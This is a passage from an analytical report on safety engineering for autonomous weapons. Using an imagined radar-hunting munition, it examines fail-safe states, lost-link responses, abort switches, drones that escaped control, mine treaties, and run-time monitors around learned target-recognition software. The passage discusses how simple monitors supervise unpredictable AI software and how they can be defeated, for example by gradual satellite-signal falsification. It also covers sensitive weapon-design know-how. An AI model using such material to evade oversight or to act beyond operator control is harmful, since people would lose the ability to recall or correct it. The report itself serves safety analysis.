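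The guide is less clear about how far AI may take part in firing. It rules out any AI control of firing systems in one place, but another precept allows autonomy to engage targets that a human has predefined. The two rules are compatible if AI only proposes the target, and simpler software checks the conditions and sends the command to fire.

The two-message rule is hardest to apply to a munition that has lost its radio link. The guide's "control entity" may be a person or authorised software, so the separate actions need not be human. The guide also allows the launch sequence to count as authorisation to fire. A crew could therefore authorise firing at launch, and software on the munition could send both messages an hour later. This would protect against a corrupted message or a single stray signal, but would do little against a mistaken identification, because the same mistake would lead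 the software to send both messages. The rule about where messages originate may be meant to prevent this, but the guide does not explain how a munition out of contact could follow it.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a weapon has two safety features that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses (1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that 5% of each feature's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Janow defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components due to a single cause, such as heat. If $p$ is the failure rate of each feature and $\beta$ is the share of failures with a common cause, the joint rate is about

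$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, and the second is 0.9 in a million. The joint rate is their sum, about 51 in a million, which is roughly fifty times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Each feature fails once in 1,000 uses | Each feature fails once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
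| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 200,000 |

If 5% of each feature's failures have a common cause, two features that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together 51 times in a million. Adding a third feature with the same failure rate only lowers this to 50 if the common cause defeats it too. Even if the two features were ten times more reliable, their joint failure rate would still be five times the one-in-a-million target.

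Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. In 1,000 trials, each feature would fail about once, and there would be only a 5% chance of seeing both fail together. The results would look like those of a weapon with independent features. Engineers therefore have to look for common causes in the design, where they are easy to miss. NASA gives the example of backup systems that are different but draw power through the same conduit, so a single cut disables them all.

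The U.S. Department of Defense recommends at least two independent features, each able to prevent a launch or firing on its own. Important data should be stored in more than one area of memory so that the computer can compare the copies before using them. Each drone in a swarm should have its own redundant navigation controls. SAE's guidelines for armed unmanned systems draw on principles from crewed aircraft, but unmanned weapons also need extra safeguards against failures that a person on board would catch. For example, a pilot who smells burning insulation can switch off a circuit that no designer thought to monitor.

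People can also be a common cause of failure. The safety devices on the Forrestal may have been independent as hardware, but each team bypassed one device because it trusted the other device. Multiplying the two devices' failure rates would not have accounted for this.

### A working weapon and the wrong target

None of these safeguards would stop the imaginary munition from attacking the weather service's storm radar. The crew launches it on purpose, so the locks in the fuze open as they should, the messages are valid, correctly addressed and in the right order, and the fuze detonates the warhead as designed.

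The fuze standards protect factory workers, soldiers and any civilians near a depot or a road, but they are not meant to cover people around the target. Under Revision E, the failure-rate calculation stops at safe separation, or at the point where friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection, which is before people around the target come into danger. Redington notes that fault-tree analysis for fuzes is "not concerned with functioning as intended".

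The Precepts Guide lists inadvertent firing and firing on unintended targets as separate mishaps. Brian Hall, then an autonomy analyst for the Joint Staff, drew a similar distinction in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017). He argued that the record of defensive weapons that already used force autonomously showed a need for safeguards against civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces as well as premature use of force.

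Under the guide, designers should "prevent" unintended firing, but only "minimize the potential" for firing at friendly or unintended targets. For the first problem, the U.S. Department of Defense specifies measures in detail, including the number and order of messages. For the second, it relies largely on whoever controls the weapon to validate the target and obtain permission. In one example, an operator mistakenly asks to fire on friendly forces, and a commander recognises them and refuses. When no human operator is watching, design features must prevent the mistake, but the guide gives much less detail about those features.

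Fuze safety and target recognition differ partly in the evidence available. Acceleration and spin are good signs that a shell has been fired, and simple parts can detect them. No comparable physical sign shows that a truck is a lawful target or the one the commander intended. Engineers can build a fuze that is safe in storage even if the software fails every time, but a munition whose target-recognition software failed every time would attack the wrong objects however good its fuze was.

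Classical safeguards help in some cases. When nobody wants the weapon to fire at all, a disconnected firing circuit stops a false radar image from causing an attack. But once the crew has sent the weapon to find a target, a better fuze makes little difference. In the earlier example of a camera-only munition, which used invented figures, the chance of striking the wrong object first was 5% even in the small search area, or 50,000 times the standard's limit for premature explosions before launch. Making the fuze ten times safer would not reduce that 5%.

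Designers can try to use two independent features in target selection, for instance by requiring both a radio receiver and a camera to recognise the target. Suppose the receiver wrongly accepts one look-alike in 100 and the camera one in 10. If their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 1,000. But a storm radar on a truck resembles the target in both its signal and its shape. If the camera also accepts half of the look-alikes that the receiver accepts, both will accept one in 200. An enemy who builds a decoy with the right signal and outline can make both sensors fail almost every time.

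## What the weapon does when something fails

Suppose the imaginary radar-hunting munition loses its radio link halfway through its search. The fuze works, and the munition is still within its area and time limit, but nobody can call it back. Its designers and crew have to choose before launch what it will do next, even if that is only to fly straight until it runs out of fuel.

### A safe state depends on the phase of the mission

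A fail-safe weapon enters a safe state when something fails. The U.S. Department of Defense's Precepts Guide describes a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. "Weapons armed" is not a safe state while a lorry is carrying the weapon to its unit, but it is a safe state during an attack, "except to the enemy". That exception does not mention civilians near the target, for whom an armed weapon is no safer than for the enemy.

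The guide's glossary defines a safe state more strictly, as one in which the system can't harm anyone or anything. By that standard, a munition with fuel and a warhead could never be safe in the air. The looser definition is more useful, but it means that no single setting is safe throughout a mission. When a machine powers up, for example, the guide calls for the engine to be off and the weapons disabled. That protects mechanics in a hangar, but switching off the engine over a town would drop the munition on the town.

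### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-deadly

A fail-operational weapon continues its task despite a fault, usually because a backup component takes over. A fail-deadly weapon attacks by default when something fails.

For the munition, a fail-safe design is usually the best choice. If its camera breaks, it can stop looking for targets and fly to an empty field. The army loses a munition and perhaps the chance to destroy a radar. A fail-operational version would need a second camera, which adds weight and cost to a weapon its users expect to lose anyway. A fail-deadly version might dive at the last truck it saw before the camera broke, even though that truck could belong to someone other than the enemy. An army might still want the enemy to believe that jamming its munitions would make them attack like this.

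A ship's missile defence is different because holding fire can get the crew killed. If a missile approaches at 300 metres per second and the radar detects it 12 kilometres away, the crew has 40 seconds. A system that shuts down when its radar fails is safe in port but may leave the crew defenceless during an attack. A fail-deadly system that fired at everything approaching once it could no longer identify friendly aircraft might shoot down the ship's own helicopter. The ship therefore needs a fail-operational defence, with a second radar on a separate power supply and a crew who can take over by hand. The system should also alert the crew when the second radar takes over, since there may be no backup if that fails too.

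The labels are harder to apply to a munition that keeps searching after it loses its communications link. If the same checks still apply, the munition is fail-operational. If an operator's approval was one of those checks, continuing without it is fail-deadly, even though every component on board works.

The U.S. Department of Defense recommends that an unmanned weapon not select and engage targets by itself after a critical fault that could affect the safety of an engagement. This suits the munition well, but it would be much less suitable for an unmanned boat that protects a crewed ship from missiles, unless another defence could take over.

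### Six possible responses

Each response to a failure protects some people or things and endangers others.

| Response | What it protects | What it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire but keep flying | People near possible targets | People below when the fuel runs out, and troops who needed the strike |
| Return to base | The machine and its secrets | People at the base, if the warhead is still armed |
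| Circle and wait for the link | The chance to finish the mission under control | Other aircraft, and the munition itself if the enemy has time to shoot it down |
| Land or crash in a chosen zone | People outside the zone | Anyone who has entered the zone since planners chose it |
| Self-destruct | Secrets, and people who might later find the warhead | Anyone nearby at the time |
| Self-deactivate | People who might later trigger the weapon | Anyone who handles the explosive that remains |

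The best response to a failure can change during a mission. Suppose the munition carries fuel for 115 minutes. It needs 20 minutes to reach the search area and 20 to get back, so it can't return if it searches for more than 75 minutes. Under the guide's seventh operational precept, OSP-7, operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during the mission, including zones where the machine can land, destroy itself or make its weapons inert. They may need to move these points, for instance if they learn that refugees have camped in the field that planners had picked for a crash.

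A machine that returns to base after a failure can still be dangerous. Under DSP-12, one of the guide's design precepts, a machine meant to return should be designed for safe recovery even when its state is unknown. In the guide's example, a drone tries to release a weapon but it sticks to the rack, and the ground crew then needs a way to make both the rack and the weapon safe. People should treat any machine that has been out of sight or out of contact as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe.

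A response that is safe for one machine can also be dangerous when several respond the same way. *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2016), a briefing from the US Navy's ordnance safety office, cites the mid-air collision at Überlingen, where two aircraft each descended to avoid the other. If jamming cuts off twenty munitions at once and they all turn for home at the same height, they might collide too.

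Demmick listed "fail safe autonomy" as a critical gap in the 2007 guide. An operator normally notices problems and responds to them, so a machine without an operator has to do both. It also needs a second response in case the first fails.

The 2021 guide partly fills this gap with DSP-11, which calls for a preconfigured safe state after any safety-significant failure. It also describes an unmanned boat whose preset safe state did little to protect anyone in its way. When the steering cable snapped, the boat switched to that state and went round in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. That would have worked here because a boat still floats with its engine off, though it can drift into other vessels.

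### A lost link, step by step

A lost link is an unplanned loss of communication between the weapon and its operator. Suppose the operator's station sends the munition a short message every second, and the messages stop 40 minutes into the search.

When the link fails, the munition can detect only that it is receiving no valid signal. It cannot tell whether the cause is a hill, a broken aerial, a jammer or a shell that has hit the control station. The link may have failed in only one direction, so an operator whose screen goes blank cannot tell whether the munition can still receive an order to abort. It is worth sending the order anyway. Under DSP-7, the operator's display should report an unexpected loss of the link immediately.

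The munition should not react to every missed message, because radio links often drop out briefly. DSP-7 calls for a predefined period of silence after which the machine reverts to a safe state, but does not say how long the period should be. Suppose the link drops out 20 times an hour, for 3 seconds on average, with longer gaps becoming exponentially rarer. Over 110 minutes of flying and searching, the choice of timeout would have these effects:

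| Timeout | Expected false alarms per mission | Distance flown before the munition reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6.9 | 250 m |
| 15 seconds | 0.25 | 750 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.002 | 1,500 m |

A 30-second timeout works well during the search, when flying another 1,500 metres does little harm. The dive lasts only 60 seconds, and the munition can no longer pull up in the last 5, so a 30-second timeout would use up more than half the time in which it could still break off. Designers may therefore want a shorter timeout for the dive, but that would make it easier for a small jammer near the target to stop the attack.

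Some losses of communication are planned. A crew may stop transmitting for ten minutes so that the enemy cannot locate its aerial, or planners may know that a ridge will block the signal. Under DSP-11, the machine should be able to distinguish these losses from unexpected ones. The simplest way is to load a schedule before launch. If the plan allows silence from minute 30 to minute 40, the munition starts its timeout at minute 40. However, a real failure at minute 31 then goes unnoticed for nine minutes.

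Next, the munition has to check whether any earlier approval is still valid. The U.S. Department of Defense recommends that after unexpected communications trouble, a weapon should not select and engage targets that an operator has not already selected. Even the operator's confirmation of a target should expire after a time that suits the mission. If the operator confirmed a radar truck 20 seconds ago, little is likely to have changed. After 40 minutes, the truck may have left and a civilian lorry may be parked in its place. The guide gives no figures, and a sensible limit depends on the target. An approval to attack a bridge can last longer than one to attack a truck, although civilians can drive onto the bridge at any time.

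The munition then carries out its preset action, which has to include a destination. In one of the guide's examples, a drone with no return points in its navigation software would keep flying out of range after losing its link.

Reconnection also carries risks. If the operator sends a command to fire just before the link fails, a relay could store it and deliver it 20 minutes later. The munition could then attack a target that the operator has forgotten about. DSP-11 therefore suggests limiting how many undelivered messages the system keeps and how long they stay valid.

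The guide describes a similar case, in which a drone has energised its weapons and received a command to fire when it loses its link. The drone has been instructed to return to base if this happens. If communications come back, the guide says the drone and its weapons should default to "the planned or expected state". This phrase is ambiguous, because both firing and flying home were planned. On the safer reading, the drone should keep flying home with its weapons safe until an operator has checked its state and issued a new command.

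### Aborting the mission

If the link is working, the operator can order the weapon into a safe state. DSP-8 calls for an abort function that does this, and OSP-10 adds that the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible". An abort involves more than stopping. For example, a drone that meets another aircraft while flying a fixed pattern has to leave the pattern and go somewhere else. Designers should list in advance which functions an operator can abort and test each transition. A separate problem is that the supervisor may not have time to use the abort.

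The U.S. Department of Defense recommends separating the abort function from the AI software, so that a fault in the software cannot block it. The abort may also need its own command pathway, to prevent a common-cause failure. A second radio on another frequency would help if the first one broke, but a jammer that covers both frequencies would block both. In a group of drones, one may fail to respond to an abort sent to all of them, so the operator should also be able to abort each one individually.

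An abort can also happen by accident. According to the blog Christian Fighter Pilot, which cites a Pentagon test report, an operator's headset wire pressed the spacebar and started the self-destruct mechanism of a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. The guide's example of a good abort switch requires two separate actions in a set order. This makes accidents less likely but takes longer, so both actions have to be quick.

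### Two drones that got away

On 2 August 2010, another Fire Scout lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that its programming should have sent it back to base, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, and the Navy found a software anomaly that had let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) puts the detour at 23 miles and describes the preset action as circling rather than returning to base. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a user's action also contributed.

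The helicopter carried no weapons and nobody was hurt, but the case shows that a lost-link procedure is software and can fail when the operator cannot correct it. According to Engadget, a software flaw also caused the loss of contact. If the same flaw disabled the lost-link procedure, this was a common-cause failure.

In early October 2024, Russia shot down one of its own S-70 drones, a large stealth aircraft, after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory, according to RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024). *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (Kostina and Kizilov, 2024) reports the British assessment that the Russians had lost control of it. That does not establish whether the link or something on board failed. The drone was probably armed, since EurAsian Times' *Russia's 1st "Stealth" Aircraft Shot Down*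 describes the remains of a guided glide bomb in the wreckage.

A fighter aircraft can thus serve as a last-resort way to abort a drone's flight. The US Air Force also used one in September 2009, when it had to bring down its own Reaper over Afghanistan. This works for a few large, expensive drones that somebody is tracking, but it would not work for hundreds of small munitions. In the Russian case, it also left wreckage that the other side could study.

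### The rules of 1907

The law has required some weapons to fail safe for more than a century. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines, whose text the US State Department reproduces, it is forbidden to use:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings
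- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark

Each rule pairs a failure with a safe state, much as DSP-11 does. A mine that has broken loose is effectively a fail-deadly weapon, because it will explode against any ship it drifts into. The one-hour rule also sets a timeout, which lets a weapon stay dangerous only briefly after its user loses control of it. In a 2-knot current, a floating mine would drift about 3.7 kilometres in that hour.

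The rules have large gaps. The convention applies only if every state in the war has joined it, and states whose mines did not yet comply only had to convert them "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, so it leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound or magnetic field.

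Iran has both types of mine. *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026) describes the Maham-1, a moored mine with contact horns, and the Maham-2, which lies on the seabed and responds to sound or magnetism. The Maham-2 can wait several days before it activates and can ignore a set number of ships before it attacks one. These features make it harder to clear, since a lane can look safe after several ships have passed. They are close to the opposite of the 1907 timeout, because the mine becomes dangerous after the crew that laid it has gone. *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that a US warplane destroyed an Iranian unmanned boat in the Strait of Hormuz on 29 November 2026, during a contested effort to clear magnetic mines.

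### Self-destruction and self-deactivation on land

States have agreed numerical limits for mines on land. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, distinguishes self-destruction, in which the mine automatically destroys itself, from self-deactivation, in which it stops working because it has irreversibly used up an essential component, such as a battery.

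Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must have both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation feature. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Self-deactivation is a back-up, and with both mechanisms at most one mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are in a marked and guarded area that keeps civilians out.

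If $s$ is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and $d$ is the share of those in which self-deactivation also fails, the protocol requires

$$s \le 0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad s \times d \le 0.001$$

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just comply. After 30 days, 1,000 of them have failed to self-destruct. Self-deactivation then has to work in 99% of those 1,000 to leave only the permitted 10 active at day 120. If only 200 (2%) had failed to self-destruct, it would have to work in 95% of them.

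The back-up has to work in mines whose first mechanism has already failed, and its reliability in those mines may differ from its reliability in mines generally. The dependence between the two mechanisms can help, because a battery that is dead from the start may prevent self-destruction but also leaves the mine without power, which is what self-deactivation is supposed to achieve. A timer fault that stops self-destruction without draining the battery leaves the mine powered.

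Even with full compliance, 990 of the 10,000 mines would no longer function but would still be lying intact on the ground with their explosive inside, and a child who found one could not tell it from the 10 that still worked. The rules are weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or similar mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". The protocol sets no failure rate for them.

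### Failure rates in the field

During the 1991 Gulf War, US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, compares their official reliability with what a clearance company found. The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time, based on proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines, none of which remained live afterwards. At that rate, about 12 of the mines used in the war would have failed. The company reported finding 1,977, or 1.7% of the total, in just one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

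The company's figures include 746 anti-tank mines of one type, but the Pentagon says it fired only 432 of that type, so some of the finds were probably misidentified or the Pentagon's records are wrong. Without that type, the total is 1,231, or about 1% of the mines used, which is still about a hundred times the official rate. The Pentagon replied to GAO that the auditors had confused unexploded ordnance with landmines and so made the failure rate look too high, but it gave no alternative count.

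The Army's own documents make the company's count more plausible. According to its field manual, 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, which would mean about 2,400 to 5,900 failures in the Gulf War. The 99.99% claim is inconsistent with both figures. Testing on proving grounds may partly explain the discrepancy, because GAO found that sand, snow, vegetation and slopes make these mines less reliable.

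None of these figures exceeds the protocol's 10% limit, which came five years after the war. They are a poor guide to how many mines could still explode. In one later test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a dud that could still go off. The clearance teams treated every dud as hazardous, and some of their members believed they had seen mines explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

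Cluster munitions show a similar gap between tests and combat. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that several governments had held up as a solution to the problem of duds, and found that around 10% probably failed in combat. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that republished the study in 2025, rejects claims that any such bomblet could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even that rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon in 2006. The charity campaigns against cluster munitions, but one of the study's authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the dud figure is simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic would apply to loitering munitions if armies used them by the million.

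Self-destruction is also dangerous when it works. A timer protects people who arrive after the mine has exploded, but it puts anyone nearby at some risk when it runs out. In March 2026, images appeared to show American anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz in Iran. In *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, CBS News relays a report by Iranian state television that the devices had killed several people. CBS could not verify the images, and the US military declined to comment. TWZ reports that crews can set mines of this type to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that a mine could therefore explode next to someone who did not know it was there.

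### The jamming dilemma

An enemy can use a jammer to defeat an autonomous weapon that stops when it loses its communications link, but if the weapon carries on without the link, its operator cannot recall it if civilians, such as children on a school bus, come near the target.

Suppose an army sends out 100 radar-hunting munitions, each of which finds something to attack, and jamming cuts 60 of them off from their operators. When the link works, operators call off one attack in 20, usually because civilians are nearby. Of the 60, 20 lose the link in the last minute before the attack, after an operator has confirmed the target. In one case in 200, something changes during that minute.

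| Preset action after losing the link | Attacks carried out | Attacks an operator would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Return without attacking | 38 | 0 |
| Finish only confirmed attacks | 58 | 0.1 |
| Carry on searching and attacking | 98 | 2.1 |

A commander would point out that the first row is too optimistic. Once the enemy learns that jamming sends the munitions home, it has every reason to jam all 100, which would reduce the number of attacks to zero. The surviving radars may then guide missiles that kill the commander's own pilots. Radio transmissions can also reveal the position of the munition or its crew. The drones that flew in a group to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were not transmitting. Armies have also always used weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells.

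The comparison with shells is the weakest part of this case. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place a person chose. The imaginary munition may choose its own target 110 minutes after launch, which leaves much more time for the facts to change. This is the argument for the off switch that the ICRC wants. The number of unwanted attacks in the table also depends on the setting. In a town, where operators might call off one attack in four, munitions that carried on would make about 10 unwanted attacks. The 40 munitions whose targets nobody had confirmed would make nearly all of them.

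Letting the munition finish only confirmed attacks avoids much of the conflict. It works against short-range jammers, which protect a target by cutting the link as the munition approaches. Until this year, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision mostly for similar last-stage homing. The 1907 rule on floating mines is a rough precedent, since it lets a mine stay dangerous for up to an hour after its user loses control. An hour would be far too long for the munition, which could fly 180 kilometres in that time. Limiting it instead to the 3.7 kilometres a mine drifts in an hour would allow 74 seconds of flight, slightly longer than its final dive.

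This compromise fails if jamming covers the whole search area, because the operator can never confirm a target. The army then has to choose between bringing the munition home and letting it select targets alone. The Precepts Guide restricts what a weapon may attack after "unexpected" communications issues, but on a heavily jammed front a commander expects to lose the link. A commander who plans for a lost link from the start could avoid that restriction, and the munition would then behave as if it had no fail-safe response to losing the link.

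Humanitarian critics and commanders may find it easier to agree about particular places than about a general rule. Over open sea, with a reliable warning to shipping and a short time limit, there may be very little that would make an operator call off an attack on a warship, so losing the ability to do so matters little. Near a town, there are many more reasons to call off an attack, which strengthens the case for bringing the munition home, even if the enemy can then save the radar by jamming. A low expected number of unwanted attacks does not settle the separate question of whether people still control a weapon that they have deliberately put beyond recall.

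## Limiting and testing software that cannot be fully predicted

A munition can detect that it has lost its radio link, but it usually can't detect that its target-recognition software is wrong. When the software mistakes a storm radar for an enemy radar, the camera, the computer and the fuze are all still working. Engineers can build simpler software to limit what the recognition software can do, and run tests to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

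### Why learned software resists the usual analysis

Suppose a programmer writes the camera software for the imaginary radar-hunting munition by hand. One rule accepts an object only if it is 9 to 12 metres long and has an antenna on top. A reviewer can read the rule, notice that a storm radar would also satisfy it, and ask for another rule. But most modern object-recognition software is trained on examples. Engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the network until it sorts the pictures correctly. Nobody writes down what distinguishes a radar truck from a crane, so a reviewer has no rule to check.

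Safety analysis of software normally starts from a specification. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code. In the Precepts Guide, the U.S. Department of Defense concedes that learned functions may have no specification to verify, and that no finite amount of testing is sure to reveal every outcome. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018), by two members of the team that updated the guide, includes a chart that labels machine learning "non-verifiable". A similar chart in the published guide labels artificial intelligence "partially verifiable".

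The guide often describes such software as nondeterministic, meaning that it can give different answers to the same scenario. A trained network with fixed weights can also be unpredictable, even if it always gives the same answer to the same image. The munition never receives exactly the same image twice, and nobody knows in advance which small differences will change the network's answer.

The software may also have learned patterns that hold only in its training pictures. If most of those pictures show radars on dirt tracks and cranes on tarmac, the network may partly have learned to recognise dirt tracks. It would do well on test pictures from the same collection but mistake a crane on a farm for a radar. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had learned to find a single missile seen at a slant. When testers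 gave it a view of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence figures implied 90%.

### A simple monitor around complex software

Run-time assurance is a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. A simple, verifiable monitor watches the complex software and overrides it when it leaves set bounds. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to control engineers in the late 1990s, one of whom later described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM wrote the main standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), for aircraft in general, not for weapons.

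Suppose the munition's learned navigation software follows a road towards the edge of the search area. Under the ASTM design, this is what should happen:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data. If the satellite receiver reports that the munition has jumped 2 kilometres in a second, the input manager rejects the reading.
2. The complex function, here the navigation software, proposes a course.
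3. The safety monitor compares the munition's position and course with the boundary, and decides whether to leave the navigation software in charge.
4. If the munition is too close, a switch disconnects the navigation software from the controls and connects a recovery function.
5. The recovery function turns the munition back towards the middle of the area. It may fly less efficiently than the navigation software, but engineers can check every line of it.

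The monitor has to act before the munition reaches the edge of the area. If the munition flies straight at the edge at 50 metres per second, and the checks and the switch take 2 seconds, it covers 100 metres before it starts to turn. It then needs about 440 metres to turn in a 30-degree bank, and its position reading may be wrong by 50 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 590 metres from the edge. A monitor that acted whenever the munition came that close would keep it out of 11% of the 400-square-kilometre area, but 46% of the 20-square-kilometre one. A monitor that also used the munition's heading would not have to act when the munition was flying parallel to the edge, but it would be harder to verify.

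Setting the trigger too cautiously has another drawback. In the 2017 edition of the standard, ASTM warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence, and that repeated recoveries in one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly. If the recovery function returns control as soon as the munition is back inside the threshold, the navigation software may steer it straight toward the boundary again.

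Nagarajan and colleagues describe two further requirements. The monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. The designer must also check that, in every condition in which the complex function operates, some monitor can detect its misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation in that condition.

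The German Aerospace Center applied the method to a cargo drone. If the drone crosses its permitted boundary, the system ends the flight so that the drone cannot fly over a populated area. In some of the standard's other examples, a pilot is the final recovery function, but a munition without a link has no pilot.

### The checkpoint before an attack

The U.S. Department of Defense applies the same idea to decisions as well as flight paths. It coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which an operator or verifiable software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. A semi-autonomous weapon carries out the plan only if the reviewer approves it, while a supervised weapon proceeds unless the reviewer intervenes. The checkpoint can also detect when the software is making decisions too quickly or too slowly for the task. It needs an alternative action for when the plan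 fails the check.

The obvious place for a checkpoint is just before the munition arms its warhead and dives. The recognition software outputs a proposed attack on an object at certain coordinates, and the checkpoint compares the proposal with the mission's limits.

| Question at the checkpoint | What the monitor compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object inside the area? | Its coordinates and the boundary | A gradual falsification of satellite signals |
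| Is there still time? | The clock and the deadline | Very little |
| Is it near a protected place? | Its coordinates and the no-strike list | A clinic that is not on the list |
| Is the software confident enough? | Its score and a threshold | A mistake with a high score |
| Do the sensors agree? | The receiver's result and the camera's | A decoy that fools both |
| Is it really a military target? | Nothing on board can settle this | Any convincing mistake |

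Raising the confidence threshold reduces false matches but does not answer the last question. Recognition software commonly gives each match a confidence score, and a monitor can easily reject every match that scores below a threshold such as 0.95. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts false matches from 0.1% of look-alikes to 0.02%. In the large area, with its 2,000 look-alikes, the expected number of false matches falls from 2 to 0.4. If no radar is present, the chance of striking a wrong object falls from 86% to 33%. The higher threshold also makes the munition miss more real radars.

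That improvement depends on the scores meaning the same thing in the field as they did in testing. The monitor uses a score from the software it is supposed to check, rather than examining the truck itself. An 80% threshold would have accepted many of the wrong answers from the program Simpson described. The Department of Defense's guide recommends rejecting predictions outside a model's confidence boundaries and passing the decision to a human, but a munition without a link to an operator can only reject the target.

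Designers could add a second neural network to check the first, but if they trained both on the same pictures, both networks might mistake dirt tracks for radars. The second network would also be as hard to verify as the first. If designers could build a monitor that reliably distinguished military radars from everything else, they could use it as the target-recognition software itself.

When an aircraft is about to hit a hill, a computer can measure the danger fairly easily, but flying out of it is hard. When a munition is about to attack the wrong truck, it can usually just hold fire, but the mistake is hard to detect. Applied strictly to targeting, the coverage rule would forbid autonomous attacks wherever no independent check of the target exists. ASTM wrote the rule for flight safety, and the Department of Defense does not impose that ban.

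Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the design around it can keep this behavior from affecting safety. The claim is plausible for a drone that must stay above a certain height. For target selection, it holds only for unexpected behavior that the system's monitor can measure.

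Independent information can narrow the gap. Suppose analysts find a radar in that morning's images, and the monitor permits attacks only within 500 metres of that spot. At 5 look-alikes per square kilometre, about 4 would be inside the permitted area, instead of 2,000. Even if the radar had left, the chance of striking a wrong object would be about 0.4%. But the munition would not attack a radar that had moved a kilometre away.

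### Separate computers and frozen learning

A monitor is of little use if the software it monitors can interfere with it. Under DSP-9, the U.S. Department of Defense recommends separating safety-related software from the rest, physically and functionally. In its example, a ground vehicle runs its stability checks on one processor and its unpredictable navigation software on another. If the navigation software crashes or fills its memory, the stability checks keep running. Separation also lets engineers verify the simple parts separately.

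Two processors can still fail from a common cause if they depend on the same sensor. Suppose an enemy makes the munition's satellite-derived position drift by 1 metre per second. No single reading looks impossible, but after 90 minutes the error is 5.4 kilometres, enough to carry the munition right across the smaller search area. A monitor on its own processor would have the same error as the navigation software unless it had another source of position, such as a comparison of the ground below with a map.

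Separation does not help if the software changes after testing. Engineers do most machine learning before deployment, but a machine could in principle keep learning during a mission. According to the guide, this would nullify the earlier validation. It would also make machines of the same type behave differently. If 100 identical munitions each learned from their own flights, the army would have 100 different programs, none of which its engineers had tested.

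DSP-13 therefore bars newly learned behaviour from affecting safety functions until someone validates it. The munition may record what it would have learned, such as how a radar looks in fog, and engineers can later test the change and install it on every munition. Under OSP-11, the operator should be able to switch learning off. A munition that has lost its link could not receive that command, so in practice the crew would have to switch learning off before launch.

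The guide says that an unmanned system must not be able to act on newly learned behaviour before validation, but it also allows learning during a mission if the likely benefit outweighs the risk of using "non-validated decision logic". The two passages can be reconciled if the exception covers only behaviour that cannot affect safety, such as a more fuel-efficient way to circle. It's hard to see how a new way of recognising targets could qualify.

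Freezing the software keeps tests relevant, but a network that learned in summer will still be no better at recognising trucks under snow.

### Rating the risk

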